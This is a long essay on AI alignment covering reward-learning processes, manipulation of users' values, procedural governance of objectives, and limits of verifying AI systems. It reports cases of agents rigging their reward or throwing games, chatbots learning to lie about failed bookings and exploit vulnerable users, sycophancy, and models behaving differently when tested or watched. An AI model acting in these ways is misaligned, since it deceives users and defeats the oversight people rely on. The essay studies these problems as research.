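Another example shows why the stricter condition matters. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent still makes the swap and then loses on purpose, because losing is much easier than winning.

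Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds in a weaker form. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same average reward function after every history, so both lead to the same best behaviour. In the chess example, the uninfluenceable counterpart also favours throwing the game, so the theorem doesn't make every unriggable process safe.

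Riggable processes can lead an agent to choices that are bad by every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother costs 1 point whichever career is right. Asking her is then worse than asking the father by both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions. The child asks her anyway, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. A second theorem shows that a process is riggable if and only if one can relabel its reward functions, in a way that preserves weighted averages, so that the best policy includes this kind of choice.

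An agent may also avoid learning. In one experiment, the agent moved around a small grid with a parent on either side, money above and a stethoscope below. Both parents were certain to say "doctor", and the agent's model included this fact. But until it asked one of them, it gave each career a probability of one half, so it went straight for the money and calculated an expected reward of 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function, which it would have learned by asking, it earned −0.1.

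Armstrong and colleagues suggest a remedy based on what would have happened without the agent. Suppose we tell an agent to maximise the reward function written in an envelope. The agent can't influence a function that someone wrote an hour ago, but if someone will write it in an hour, the agent can write its own instead. If we tell the agent to maximise what someone would have written in an hour had nobody switched it on, it has nothing to gain by tampering with the envelope. However, it then has to work out what people would have written, and it must ignore anything they learned from living with the agent.

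A system that changes what people want is a problem for the process view. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while the system runs will "almost certainly be riggable". The panel's monthly vote on a feed's objective is one such process. If the feed scores higher when the panel chooses replies as the objective, and the panel's members read the feed, it can raise its score by showing them posts that make replies seem valuable. The platform could choose members who don't use the feed, but they would know less about what it does to its readers.

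The theorems concern an agent that tries to maximize whatever reward function it ends up with and knows how its actions affect that function. A simple ranking model that only predicts tomorrow's clicks doesn't take next month's vote into account, but it could still shift the votes by accident.

### What models learn from users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training produces such behaviour. The researchers trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users, starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the best and worst conversations and repeated the cycle.

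Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal and who rewarded support for the idea. It learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed out of the user's sight. It also learned to agree with extreme political views. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

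The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable, with backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse than before training on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. Average approval can therefore be a poor guide to how a system treats the people it can most easily influence.

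Two safeguards worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data improved the therapy chatbot's scores on safety tests but had little effect on its behaviour, even when such data made up 75% of the training material. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

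In most of these cases, the chatbot gets good ratings without changing what people want. The case closest to Alice's is a task in which users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking. Those who went ahead had a pleasant experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. The study provides good evidence that models can learn to exploit flawed feedback, but little evidence about gradual changes in real people's values.

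In a milder episode involving real users, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people and endorsed their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial had seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The episode illustrates how users' current approval can mislead developers, though it doesn't show that the update changed what users valued.

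### How well AI persuades

An influence incentive is dangerous only if a system can act on it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had helped choose the issues, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes.

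The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters didn't close the gap even after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. But the AI's advantage over these coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to a debater's message length and writing speed.

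The likely explanation is the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and conditions with more claims changed opinions more. Accuracy seemed to matter little. Participants whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think that the partner had lied. This is a problem for any process that relies on people to correct a system, because they may approve of a long argument even when it is false.

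The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and professional fundraisers by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

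One conversation with an AI told to persuade therefore has a real but mostly temporary effect. Alice's assistant would have far more opportunities to persuade her, because it could repeat its message every day, learn what works on her and control some of what she sees. These experiments don't measure whether repeated contact produces lasting change, which is the more important question for alignment. They did measure opinions about policies and willingness to donate, but these may be easier to change than what a person values most.

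### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Forbidding all influence would rule out teaching and therapy, which people often seek because they want to change. Distinguishing acceptable changes from unacceptable ones is more promising. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) treat alignment as the problem of governing how people's preferences develop as they use AI, rather than satisfying the preferences they have at one moment.

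One account divides preferences into layers. Alice, for example, has a short-term want (fast food), a practical goal (better health), an idea of the kind of person she is, and more abstract values such as security. These layers can conflict, and they change at different speeds. Interaction also helps create preferences. In a well-known experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when researchers described the same results as survival rates rather than death rates. If questions can have this effect, a company that surveys its users to learn their values is also influencing them.

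For Kanwal and Tran, a good system keeps the development of people's values coherent, grounded in knowledge and open to their approval on reflection. It also limits manipulation and leaves people better able to act when they are uncertain. The assistant that soothed Alice would do badly by these criteria if it played down the risks to her health. An assistant that explained the risks, helped her think about them and respected her decision would do better.

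The criteria still require difficult judgements. If Alice approves of her new diet only because the assistant calmed her down, her approval comes from the process it is supposed to test. Asking for her approval beforehand would avoid this, but would rule out changes that people can appreciate only after they have happened, such as Diana's. Coherence is an ambiguous sign of health, because a person may be perfectly coherent even after a system has locked them into one set of preferences. Limiting manipulation also requires deciding what counts as manipulation.

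Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, addresses that last difficulty in *The Value Change Problem*. She accepts that values can change legitimately and looks at how a change comes about. In her view, a change is illegitimate if it damages a person's ability to influence how their own values develop. A teenager who takes up a friend's hobby can usually question it, try something else and drop it later. Maya is less able to do this if the app stops showing her anything that might revive her interest in serious articles. Ammann also warns that illegitimate change can leave people with poorer and less subtle values.

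Her test explains why two people with the same old and new preferences might have different complaints, a difference that can't be seen from the numbers in Maya's table. But it doesn't specify how much loss of control is too much. A participant in the persuasion experiments could argue with the AI or end the conversation, but could hardly check 37 claims in 15 minutes. The patient with dementia is losing the ability to shape her own values even though no one is influencing her, so the test can't determine which of her wishes the clinic's assistant should follow.

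Designers could try to include such judgements in the objective. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one cognitive state to another, as well as events in the world. Maya might then penalize a new taste heavily if the app produced it by hiding articles, and not at all if she picked it up from a friend. This would let her set terms for how she may change without forbidding change. However, Maya might later want different terms, perhaps because of the app, and the designers would have to decide whether she may replace the original ones.

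## Whether a process needs an objective of its own

If Maya may revise the terms on which an app can change her, someone has to decide how she does so, and perhaps who may alter that decision later. Defenders of fixed objectives see this as a general weakness of processes, arguing that a process is harder to specify than an objective and that every process has an objective anyway, whatever its supporters call it. One version of the second argument is certainly true, but it applies to everything, not just to processes.

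### A reward for doing what the policy does

Take a policy π that chooses an action π(h) after each history h, without any randomness. Define a reward that pays for exactly those actions:

r(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise

A system that follows π receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so its discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Any policy that ever acts differently receives less. If γ is 0.9, π receives a total of 10, and a policy that departs from it only at the third step receives 9.19. A policy that chooses between two actions by coin toss can't be the only best policy, because always taking the action with the higher reward would do at least as well. But giving either action a reward of 1 makes it one of the best.

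In the debate about whether the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms show that advanced AI will pursue goals, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that they don't. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* restates his reasoning that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) gives an example from this debate of a creature that just twitches on the ground. It maximises a utility function that returns 1 whenever the creature does what it in fact does.

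The same premise makes the claim that every process has an objective empty. The panel that votes each month on a feed's weights maximises a reward for casting the votes it casts, but so does a panel that votes by rolling dice. Nobody can calculate this reward without already knowing the policy, so it can't help anyone design one. Every policy also has zero regret under its own reward, so nothing the panel does could count as an error.

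### What a substantive version needs

Saying that a process has an objective is informative if the objective is simpler than the policy and predicts what the process will do in new cases. "Win the game" is a short description of a chess program, and it predicts that the program will usually take an undefended queen in a new position. A table of the program's moves in every position would be too large to store. By contrast, a thermostat's rule, "switch the heating on below 20 degrees", is already as short as any statement of its aim, so stating the aim adds nothing.

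Suppose the panel votes each month on whether replies should count for more or less, and ten yes-or-no facts might matter, such as whether complaints rose. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible situations, so a full table of the panel's votes takes 1,024 bits, one for each situation. A reward for matching the panel's votes contains the same table. After 50 votes in different situations, that reward fits all 50 but predicts none of the votes in the other 974.

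Suppose someone finds an objective that takes only 30 bits to state and matches all 50 votes. There are about a billion objectives of that length. If the panel had voted by tossing a coin, the chance that any of them would match every vote would be at most 2³⁰/2⁵⁰, or about one in a million. The match is therefore good evidence that the objective captures something about the panel, and the objective can be used to predict votes in the remaining situations.

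An objective implies a vote only when combined with beliefs about what the vote will do. For this test to work, the investigator must settle those beliefs in advance, because odd enough beliefs could make any objective fit the votes. The length of an objective also depends on the language used to state it. Brevity isn't enough, because "every vote is worth 1" is very short but is consistent with any vote.

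Whether a process has an objective in this sense is an empirical question. If "don't let advertising revenue fall" predicts the panel's votes better than the reasons its members give, the process has an objective, even if it isn't called one, and its users should know. Such an objective can arise without anyone choosing it, since a platform that dissolves any panel that costs it money will end up with panels that protect revenue.

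Some processes have an obvious target. Spizzirri makes this criticism of iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal to break the supervision of AI into simpler problems that a person or a trusted model can check. Each round of judgements becomes the target for the next, so Spizzirri calls the result a chain of closures, although each closure is smaller than the one it replaces.

If no short objective predicts the panel's decisions, because its members change their minds when they hear new arguments, the process isn't simply a hidden objective. But its supporters give up some predictability, since they can say who will decide and how, but not what the decision will be.

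The process isn't necessarily harder to write down than a fixed objective. The panel's rules might fit on two pages, while Marklund and colleagues' example of a safe objective needed billions of bits. The process also needs information about what people want, but people can supply it vote by vote, when they know which outcomes are achievable. The difficulty is in designing the panel's rules.

### Who takes part and how disagreements end

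Suppose a panel of three must choose which measure the feed should favour. Ana ranks likes first, then replies, then time spent. Ben ranks replies first, then time spent, then likes. Chloe ranks time spent first, then likes, then replies. Under the rules, the panel first votes between two of the measures, then between the winner and the third.

| First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Likes beat replies | Time spent beats likes | Time spent |
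| Replies beat time spent | Likes beat replies | Likes |
| Time spent beats likes | Replies beat time spent | Replies |

Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. The members could vote on the order, but each would favour the order that leads to their preferred measure, so their preferences over orders would form the same circle. This is a small example of the regress of procedures, in which a procedure for settling disagreements needs a rule, and settling disagreement about that rule needs another procedure.

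Most panels have less awkward preferences, but no voting rule avoids the problem entirely. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking breaks at least one of a few modest conditions, such as that no single person always gets their way. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) points out that democratic methods of setting alignment targets face the same kind of impossibility. It also describes work that lets different groups set their own targets. This removes the need for a single ranking, but someone must then decide which groups have authority over which matters.

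Membership raises a similar difficulty, because a vote can't settle who takes part unless somebody has already decided who may vote. The panel's members can vote to admit non-users whom the feed affects, but those non-users can't vote on their own admission.

### Specifying the procedure instead of the content

Moral constructivists hold that rational procedures produce moral truths, which do not exist beforehand. Spizzirri takes Christine Korsgaard as his main example. If constructivists are right, designers could specify the correct procedure and let it determine the moral content, which is roughly what coherent extrapolated volition is meant to do.

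Spizzirri considers this a stronger objection to his argument than moral realism, because it supplies a method. He answers that designers must specify the procedure as well, and that Korsgaard, T. M. Scanlon and Jürgen Habermas disagree radically about what results it gives. Data about behaviour can't determine which of them is right. The procedure may also give different results in a world that AI has transformed.

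The disagreement has practical effects, as the earlier example of the chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories shows. There, 1,000 readers would gain 1 each and ten authors would lose 50 each. Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, and he compares people's objections one person at a time. His test favours the authors, since each would lose far more than any reader would gain. Habermas asks what everyone affected could accept in free and open discussion, so his test gives no answer until they have talked.

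Spizzirri's point about a transformed world is less convincing. A procedure that gives new answers in new circumstances is working as intended, provided that people run it again. It fails in the way he describes only if designers run it once, or prevent it from using concepts that nobody had when they wrote it.

The regress also applies to his own proposal. An open specification requires continual dealings with moral agents, so someone must decide who counts as one. It also requires moral discussion that can change the participants' minds, and someone must judge whether a given conversation was a discussion or a sales pitch. The standards for these decisions are rules of procedure, even if nobody writes them as code.

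### Moving the problem to fairer ground

A version of the regress underlies Großmann's objection that Gabriel and Keeling move the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. He cites a related argument by Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik that combining people's preferences can relocate normative choices without removing them.

Moving a problem is still progress if it makes the problem easier to solve. Two people who want different parts of a cake may never agree on which part is better, but they can agree that one will cut and the other choose. The cutter makes two pieces they value equally and is content with either. The chooser takes the piece they prefer, which might be worth 70% of the cake by their own measure. Neither has to accept the other's tastes, and they don't need a common measure of value.

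Gabriel and Keeling's best reply to the relocation objection has the same form: people who disagree about values may still agree on fair terms. Gabriel (2020) had already argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the central task is to find fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify true moral principles. If Ana, Ben and Chloe draw lots to decide the order of their votes, two of them will dislike the result, but none can complain that the draw favoured someone else.

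One procedure of this kind is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* applies it to principles for AI. It argues that one advantage of choosing principles is that the public can evaluate them more easily than a large dataset of individual choices. In five studies with 2,508 participants, people who chose without knowing their place in the group more often wanted an AI assistant to help the worst-off members first. They were also more likely to stand by their choice once they knew how it affected them.

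This is encouraging evidence that a procedure can produce principles that last, but Großmann's objection still partly applies to the veil. John Harsanyi imagined a chooser who has an equal chance of being anyone and maximises expected utility. That person would let the chatbot reproduce the stories, because the expected gain is (1,000 − 500)/1,010, or about 0.5. A chooser who follows Rawls and guards against the worst position would forbid it, because the worst-off would lose 50. Both choose from behind a veil, but they treat risk differently.

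Dividing the cake also differs from what alignment often involves, because both parties are present, each piece affects only the person who eats it, and they divide it once. A general-purpose chatbot affects people who never took part in choosing its principles. In Nautilus' *Who should make the rules that govern AI?*, some of the researchers behind the veil studies say they want everyone affected to have a say, and want to gather views repeatedly because they are likely to change. They say it is still unresolved how to do this fairly. According to MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI all fail to give morally controversial outputs enough political legitimacy.

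Even if everyone agreed on a process, other problems would remain. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) distinguishes three sources of misalignment: objectives that are imperfect proxies, gaps in what people know about a system, and conflict among the people it should serve. A fair process mainly addresses the last of these.

His example of predictive policing illustrates the gap. Suppose the residents of a city agree, by a procedure they all accept, that police should patrol where crime is highest, and the system uses arrests as its proxy for crime. If two districts have equal crime but one starts with 60% of the patrols, it will also produce about 60% of the arrests. Patrols that follow arrests will then stay at 60%, and the data won't reveal the mistake. The residents reached their agreement fairly, but they didn't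 learn from it that arrests depend partly on where the police already patrol.

LaCroix also doubts that real institutions can ever be fully fair, because some participants have more power, expertise and information than others. His objections don't favour a fixed objective, because that is a proxy too, and residents who had permanently settled on arrests as their objective would have no occasion to find out what was wrong with it. LaCroix concludes that alignment needs continuing governance.

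### Whether a rule of change can change itself

The panel's third kind of rule, about how to change the rules, raises a puzzle. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross presented it in 1969, using the section of Denmark's constitution on amendments. A simpler case has the same structure. Suppose the panel can change its rules only if two-thirds of the members agree. Two-thirds then vote to replace this rule with one requiring three-quarters.

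If the new rule gets its authority from the old one, we have derived "only three-quarters can change the rules" from "only two-thirds can change the rules". The conclusion contradicts the premise, and Ross held that no valid inference can work that way. He concluded that the amendment must rest on a higher, unwritten norm. Under this norm, people must obey the authority the section names until that authority appoints a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. No one can use the amendment procedure to change this norm.

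Adding dates seems to remove the contradiction, but only by including Ross's higher norm in the old rule. If the old rule governs changes up to the day of the vote and the new one governs changes afterwards, then the old rule must have meant "two-thirds, until two-thirds decide otherwise".

In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), the American philosopher Peter Suber accepted that self-amendment looks contradictory if law is a system of deductions, but observed that legal systems do it anyway. He argued that a new rule of change is valid because people accept it, whether or not it follows from the old one. Suber also invented Nomic, a game in which every move is a proposal to change the rules. Some rules start as "immutable", but players can change even these if they first vote unanimously to make them mutable.

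The logical puzzle hardly arises for a computer program, which can overwrite the routine that installs its updates and run the new routine from then on. For alignment, the important question is where the new rule gets its authority. Ross argues that it comes from a norm outside the written rules, while Suber argues that it comes from people's acceptance. H. L. A. Hart, the British legal philosopher, similarly held that a legal system's ultimate rule exists because officials in fact use it to identify the law, and that no further rule makes it valid.

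On this view, the regress of procedures ends in a practice, which also settles what the rules mean. In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, Caputo (2024) describes how law makes general rules specific by applying them to case after case, so that people can agree on what a rule requires while still disagreeing about values. He suggests that AI could generate cases to do the same for the principles it follows. But an AI system can't supply the practice alone. Even if it stores a perfect copy of the panel's rules, once the people have stopped meeting, nobody is left whose acceptance could make a revision valid.

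Lawmakers sometimes try to put a rule beyond change. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that affect certain principles, including human dignity and democracy. It doesn't list itself among the things it protects, so on a literal reading parliament could repeal the ban and then change the principles. Most German constitutional lawyers reject that reading, so the protection depends on how they interpret the text as well as on what it says.

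### What has to stay fixed

A rule of change that can change itself can destroy the process it belongs to. Suppose a panel of nine may change any rule by a two-thirds vote. Six members vote to expel the other three. Four of the remaining six then expel the other two, and three of the remaining four expel the fourth. Finally, two of the last three expel the third, so after four valid votes two people control the feed.

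Every step followed the rules in force at the time, so following the rules can't be what makes a revision a correction. Whether a revision is a correction has to be judged by a standard that the revision didn't introduce. The panel's original standards could serve this purpose, but holding every revision to them would bring back a fixed objective and treat every sincere change of mind as a mistake.

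A more modest rule is to fix a standard for each revision. Whoever proposes a revision states beforehand what problem it should solve and what result would count as failure. Großmann compares the assessment of alignment to negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time and not by how it turned out. If the panel lowers the weight on replies because it expects fewer hostile posts within three months, it should keep that test for the three months and can then adopt another.

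Otto Neurath compared revising knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. By this analogy, no rule has to be permanent, as long as enough stays in place to judge each change. But gradual change isn't sufficient. The panel of nine kept most of its rules at every vote and still failed, because each revision removed the people who objected to it.

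The people a revision affects should therefore always be able to object to it and have it reversed, and neither the system nor a majority should be able to take this power from them against their will. Someone must be able to object for those who can't, such as the clinic's patient with dementia. The objectors also need sources of judgement that the system hasn't shaped, or it could preserve their right to object while removing their wish to use it. How they object, who represents them and what they value may all change.

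Spizzirri's signs of a working open specification also imply something fixed. One sign is that the system resists drift towards its other goals, and someone has to apply that criterion. He acknowledges that the monitoring this requires is also a specification that could close, and he doesn't know whether oversight of an open system can stay open.

A defender of fixed objectives could write the condition about objecting and reversal as a function worth 1 when it holds and 0 when it doesn't. That would be a fixed objective in form, but it would fail the test for a substantive one, because countless different feeds would score 1 and one could predict almost nothing from the function about what the panel will choose. It would also be dangerous to tell a powerful system to maximise this function, because the system might protect people's power to object by preventing them from ever giving it up.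 The condition works better as a limit that people enforce on revisions, including revisions to how they enforce it.

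## Verifying a fixed system and a changing one

People can enforce a limit on a system only if they can check whether the system keeps to it. Verification means establishing, by proof or by testing, that a system has a stated property. Fixed systems seem easier to verify because what engineers learn about them stays true, while a changing system may need to be checked again after each change. The size of this advantage depends on which property people want to verify and on whether the system's environment stays the same.

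### Proof by invariant

Suppose a feed gives a post w points for each predicted like and subtracts v points for each predicted block. The platform has promised that no post will get a positive score if its predicted blocks exceed a fifth of its predicted likes. With w = 1 and v = 5, the promise holds. For example, a post with 100 predicted likes and 21 predicted blocks scores 100 − 105 = −5. If the feed never changes, an engineer only needs to check w and v once.

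If a panel revises the weights every month, the engineer has to show that no permitted revision breaks the promise. Nobody can check every future pair of weights separately, but the engineer can look for an invariant, a condition that every permitted change leaves true. The proof has three parts:

- The condition holds at the start.
- If the condition holds before a permitted change, it holds afterwards.
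- Whenever the condition holds, so does the promise.

Here the condition is v ≥ 5w. Suppose the rules let the panel raise v, lower w (but not below zero), or multiply both by the same positive number. None of these changes can bring v below 5w, so the promise holds after any sequence of permitted revisions.

A property can hold today without being an invariant. Suppose the panel votes in March on weights that take effect in April. During March the live weights are 1 and 5, and the newly approved weights, stored until April, are 1 and 3. The feed passes every test in March but breaks the promise in April. An invariant would have to cover both the live and the stored weights.

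Invariants suit the parts of a system that engineers can describe exactly. Nobody knows how to write "treats patients' wishes properly" as a condition on billions of weights and then prove that a night's training preserves it. Engineers can instead put a small, fixed program around the part that learns. If a clinic's assistant can send records only through a program that requires a doctor's signature, and updates can't change that program, then engineers can prove that no record leaves without a signature, whatever the assistant learns, though not that the doctor should have signed.

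### The price of testing

Where engineers can't find a proof, they test. Suppose they want to show that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is at most

0.999ⁿ

A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 0.999^n chance of passing n independent trials without a failure, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. If a system passes about 3,000 trials without a failure, its testers can therefore have 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This confidence comes from the test, because a system with a higher failure rate would pass less than one time in 20.

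A system with a new version every day needs that test every day, or about 1.1 million trials a year (365 × 2,995). Each test is another chance for a bad version to pass, so 95% confidence that no bad version passes during the year requires more trials, about 8,900 per version or 3.2 million a year.

Strict tests also reject good systems. A system that fails once in 10,000 requests fails at a tenth of the allowed rate, but it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 trials. Daily tests would wrongly reject about 94 of its releases a year. Testers who allow one failure cut the chance of a wrong rejection to about 8%, but they need about 4,740 trials per version.

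These figures assume that:

- the version stays the same throughout its test;
- test requests come at random from the mix that real users send, and no result affects another;
- the testers recognise every failure;
- the system doesn't behave differently because it is under test;
- nobody has used the results to adjust the system;
- nothing learned about yesterday's version counts for today's.

The last assumption is why changing systems need so many trials, and it is often too pessimistic. Suppose engineers can show that each update changes the system's answer to at most 1 request in 100,000. Thirty updates can then raise the failure rate by at most 3 in 10,000, so a system that starts below 7 in 10,000 stays below 1 in 1,000 for a month. Showing that it starts below 7 in 10,000 takes about 4,280 trials, and repeating the test every 30 days takes about 52,000 a year, a twentieth of the original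 figure. Showing that an update changed so few answers takes about 300,000 comparisons of old and new answers, but a computer can make them without anyone judging whether an answer was good. This method no longer reduces the number of trials when updates change many answers, as they would if people had revised their idea of a good answer.

Fixed systems have a bigger advantage when failures must be very rare. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) expects society to demand a failure rate of at most 1 in a billion from high-impact systems. At that rate, a system making 1,000 decisions a second would still fail about once every 11.6 days. Confirming the rate takes about 3 billion trials without a failure. A fixed system working at that speed makes 3 billion decisions in 35 days, but a version that lasts one day makes only 86 million, too few to confirm the rate from its own use, however well it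 behaves. Collecting the evidence from real use, though, means taking the risk before knowing how large it is.

A failure rate also doesn't identify which requests fail. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. If all of those cases contain the same phrase, anyone who discovers it can make the system fail every time.

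### Programs that nobody can certify

Rice's theorem, from 1953, limits how far engineers can replace testing with proof, even when the programs are fixed. For any property of what programs do, if some programs have it and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether the program has that property. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is under 100 lines long.

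Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one before it may run, to make sure it will never "open the safe". One program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture there is no such number, but nobody has proved it, so nobody knows whether the program is safe, even though it is short, readable and completely fixed. A gatekeeper that could judge every program could also determine whether any given calculation ever ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

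The gatekeeper can confirm a violation of this rule by watching the safe open, but with some other rules, even violations can't always be confirmed. One such rule is that a program's published report must be the same whatever a certain secret is. Two reports that match so far may differ later, and if one is shorter, an observer can't tell whether the program has finished writing it or is still running. No procedure can confirm every case of compliance with this rule, and none can confirm every violation.

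A time limit makes the question answerable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until time is up. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than that on every program. A program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts, so any gatekeeper that finishes early is wrong about that program. Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight gatekeepers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, and only the gatekeeper that used the full time was ever right.

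He also generated 2.2 million programs at random, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but a 128-step test missed none whose safety he could determine. The obstacle therefore comes mostly from programs designed to be difficult. AI systems are not random and are not usually designed to defeat a gatekeeper, though overoptimisation can push a system towards whatever its test fails to measure.

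### Finite systems with too many cases

Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through every case, but there are usually too many. A system with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible combinations of them, and a system with 300 has more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yao proves that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, which means that one bad input is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but nobody knows a fast general way to confirm that no bad input exists. His proof turns a logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is true for every combination of inputs.

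Großmann summarises a related result from Agarwal (2026). For feed-forward networks, in which information passes once from input to output, checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. For designs that can run any program, no method can check such a property in every case.

Yao claims that his result also covers systems with a small permitted error rate, but the theorem applies only if that rate is smaller than the lowest error rate an imperfect system can have. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, all equally likely, a single bad combination gives an error rate of about 1 in a million, so the theorem covers only tolerances that a perfect system alone could meet. Testers who accept 1 in 1,000 need just the 3,000 trials. The threshold shrinks as systems grow. With 30 inputs it is below 1 in a billion, so for larger systems the tolerance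 that Yao thinks society will demand falls outside his theorem. Testing to that level still takes many trials, but only because the failures are rare.

Another of his theorems is that safe policies take up zero volume in the space of possible policies, so training will almost never find one. But in his own simulation, 186 of 50,000 simple policies drawn at random (0.372%) met his safety threshold. If safe policies took up no volume, he should have found none.

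Yao's best argument for studying the worst case is that a capable system with the wrong objective will search for weak points, so situations that would otherwise be rare become common. This is a good reason to distrust average failure rates for such a system, but it has less force for a system that isn't searching for weak points.

### Good behaviour for more than one reason

A system may also pass its tests by following a norm that its designers never intended. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must reach a goal without touching lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails mark the safe route. Three possible agents behave identically in these tests. One avoids lava, another depends on the guardrails and fails without them, and a third takes the safe route where it sees many guardrails and a risky shortcut elsewhere.

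In real use, only half the layouts have guardrails, so the agent that depends on them fails about half the time. The earlier arithmetic would put its failure rate below 0.3% after 1,000 successes, but that estimate is wrong here because the tests did not come from the same mix of layouts as real use.

Santos-Grueiro proves that behaviour cannot reveal a system's norm under three assumptions: the tests cover finitely many situations, the system can respond to cues associated with testing, and some other norm would produce the same behaviour in the tests but not elsewhere. This result, which he describes as conditional, follows almost at once from the assumptions, so the important question is how often they hold. He fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled a test and to behave differently when the signal was implicit. This confirms that people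 can build such a model but doesn't show that ordinary training produces one. Großmann cites evidence closer to ordinary training from Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who found that models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks.

Testers can reduce the problem by making tests look like real use. If I is the amount of information that the cues carry about whether the system is under test, the probability of any action can differ between testing and use by at most

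√(2I)

With I = 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the difference is at most 10 percentage points. To keep it below 0.1 percentage points, the cues can carry no more than 0.0000005 nats, which would require an almost perfect disguise.

None of this depends on whether the system changes. People who observe a system in real use don't have to simulate real use, which favors the process view. But the system may still detect which of its actions they review. Großmann cites a study by Kale and colleagues (2026) in which monitoring became less reliable when agents knew someone was watching.

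### Designs that engineers can check

Developers need to verify only the program they intend to use, not every possible program, and they can choose a design that makes this easier. Melo and colleagues (2025) propose systems that are finite and always halt, so that a checker can, in principle, examine every case. Pérez-Acle's results agree with this for small systems, since he exactly classified all 2,744 possible three-state systems.

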